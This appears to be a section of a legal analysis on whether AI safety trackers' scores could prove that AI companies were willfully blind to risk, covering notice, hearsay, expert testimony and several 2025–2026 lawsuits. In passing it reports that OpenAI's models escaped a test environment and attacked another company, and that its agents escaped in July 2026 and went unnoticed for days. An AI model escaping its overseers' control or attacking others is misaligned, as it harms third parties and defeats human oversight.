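The critic could not infer willful blindness from that. *The T.J. Hooper* is about negligence, which doesn't depend on what the tug owners believed. When almost every company receives a zero, a particular company is about equally likely to receive one whether or not it avoided testing. In the earlier calculation, that zero would multiply the odds by about 1 and leave the reader's estimate at 20 per cent. A whole industry could deliberately avoid a subject, but proving it would take evidence such as messages between companies, or similar instructions inside several of them.

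A company stands out only if it does something that the others did not, as OpenAI did when it removed its promise.

### When a warning puts a company on notice

Trackers can affect a later case by warning a company, even if their scores prove nothing about its past conduct. A company that has received a specific warning is what lawyers call "on notice", and it can't plausibly say that the danger never occurred to anyone there.

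In July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before giving it to employees broadly. If OpenAI now gives employees broad access to a new model without first assessing those risks, and something goes wrong, a plaintiff could cite the recommendation. But it would not be evidence of what OpenAI's managers thought when they released earlier models to staff. Anyone citing a tracker this way therefore has to compare when the warning reached the company with when the company acted.

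The warning also has to reach someone responsible. OpenAI answered the Institute's survey and responded to the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, so people there dealt with both organizations. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so it could more easily say that nobody responsible had read the questions.

A direct and specific warning is much better evidence of what a company knew than a published report that gives it a letter grade for risk assessment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who says she notified OpenAI of abuse by a user. According to her, the company acknowledged that the matter was "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't follow up or restrict his account. The user was later arrested on four felony counts. If her account is true, OpenAI knew about a specific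 danger from a specific person, and its reply shows that it read the warning.

A company's own incidents can also give it better notice of a danger than outside criticism does. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had listed loss of control as a risk to assess, and its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it considered the danger far-fetched, and a plaintiff could make that point without citing a tracker.

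A company that has notice of a warning may still not believe it. It can investigate and conclude that the critic is wrong, and a written record of that investigation would be a good defense. If it reads the warning and does nothing, it may be reckless, but that alone doesn't make it willfully blind.

A company could also try to avoid being put on notice. Some technology companies have told their engineers not to read other firms' patents, because knowing about a patent can increase the damages for infringing it. If an AI company told its safety staff not to read outside criticism or test results, that instruction would be better evidence of willful blindness than any tracker grade.

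### Tracker evidence in court

Suppose a lawyer wants to prove that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without a risk tier for loss of control. If she offers the Midas Project's entry as proof, OpenAI can object that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. She can avoid this objection by using OpenAI's own framework and system card, because federal rules generally allow a party to use its opponent's statements against it. The jury may never see the entry, even though it helped her find those documents.

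She could still offer the entry to prove that OpenAI had received a warning. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the Midas Project was right, so the hearsay rule doesn't apply. The judge could tell the jury to consider the entry only as evidence of notice.

An expert witness would probably have to introduce the scores. Federal judges must check that an expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably, and they often ask about error rates and published standards. None of the four trackers could give the judge a measured rate of agreement between independent raters. SaferAI would probably do best because it published its criteria and its reasons for every score. The Future of Life Institute would find it harder to defend averages of confidential grades. A lawyer cross-examining Stein-Perlman could quote his statement that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

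Even an expert with an excellent method usually can't testify about what a company intended. In 2004, in litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin, a federal court in New York excluded experts' opinions about the manufacturer's motives because jurors could draw such conclusions themselves. An expert on AI testing could explain that a test was unusually weak and describe a better one. The jury would then have to decide, from this and other evidence, whether somebody had made the test weak on purpose.

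Trackers may be more useful at the start of a lawsuit. When a defendant asks a federal court to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly support the claim. If the case survives, the plaintiff can demand internal messages, drafts and test logs, and question witnesses under oath. A well-documented tracker entry might help a complaint get that far, though the plaintiff would still have to prove the allegations at trial.

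*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case in which comparing documents had this effect. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It also had to describe the accident to federal and state regulators, and the full account reached the public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued in *Shamoon v. GM*. In March 2025 the court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found that the gaps between them were enough for the investors to plead both that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind.

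The court also let investors sue over Cruise's description of its cars as having "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. An AI company's statement that a model is below its "High" threshold could be open to a similar challenge, since the company has published a definition to compare it with, and trackers already make this kind of comparison.

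*Shamoon* is only a partial precedent for critics of AI companies. The investors alleged that Cruise had deceived them about an accident whose facts it had to report, not that it had been willfully blind. The regulatory record was also much better evidence than anything a tracker has.

New laws will create more records of that kind. Pao and colleagues report that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A Connecticut law requires large developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Directors who receive these summaries will find it hard to claim ignorance. If a manager discouraged employees from reporting to keep the summaries empty, that would be strong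 evidence of avoidance.

The same lawyers advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. This is sensible legal advice, but companies that follow it will give trackers fewer precise claims to check.

Regulators can obtain the internal evidence more easily than trackers can. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can demand detailed information about a company's practices without alleging a violation. It did so in September 2025 with companies that offer companion chatbots, asking among other things what they had told users and parents about negative effects. An agency could use a tracker's entry to decide which documents to request, even if it never cites the entry.

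### Whether anyone has made the argument

There appears to be no public complaint, court ruling, official inquiry or scholarly article that cites these trackers as evidence of willful blindness. AI companies face many lawsuits, so an isolated citation could easily have gone unnoticed. Official bodies have occasionally repeated a tracker's results, as the ITU did with the Seoul Tracker, but those results were a tally of compliance, not a finding about intent.

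Florida's lawsuit shows what evidence a state can use instead. Its factual allegations cite none of the four trackers' entries or scores. The complaint does cite the Future of Life Institute, but only a 2015 post containing a remark by Altman about AI and the end of the world. The evidence comes mainly from journalism, court testimony, OpenAI's statements and research on chatbots. Some comes from other watchdogs, such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers and recorded ChatGPT's responses. That kind of test produces new facts about the product, whereas the four trackers mostly reinterpret documents that a state's lawyers can already read.

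One allegation comes fairly close to avoidance. Before a release in 2023, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's president that a model didn't need a safety review, citing legal advice. The general counsel, when asked about this, allegedly said he was "confused where sam got that impression". If a witness confirmed the exchange, it would be evidence that Altman had kept a model from being reviewed. It wouldn't show that he thought the model was probably dangerous, and he may have misunderstood the advice.

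But Florida's main argument is that OpenAI and Altman "know ChatGPT's dangers but ignore them", which is a claim of actual knowledge. Florida also doesn't need to prove willful blindness to collect penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Under its consumer protection law, a violation is "willful" if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and "should have known" covers ordinary carelessness.

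In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the plaintiffs say the company didn't discover until days later, and with other incidents reported in the press. Such a delay could mean that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted it to be poor. The suit also relies on the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These warnings are evidence that the companies believed in a general danger, but not that they believed a particular model posed it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier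 AI* (2026) reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

Outside groups can also help with a lawsuit without their work being used as evidence. When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, was technical adviser to their lawyers, according to its *Litigation Case Study*. Raine was a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. People who run trackers could do similar work. Someone who has spent years comparing versions of OpenAI's framework would know which changes looked odd, roughly when the company made them, and whose emails from around then a lawyer should ask to see.
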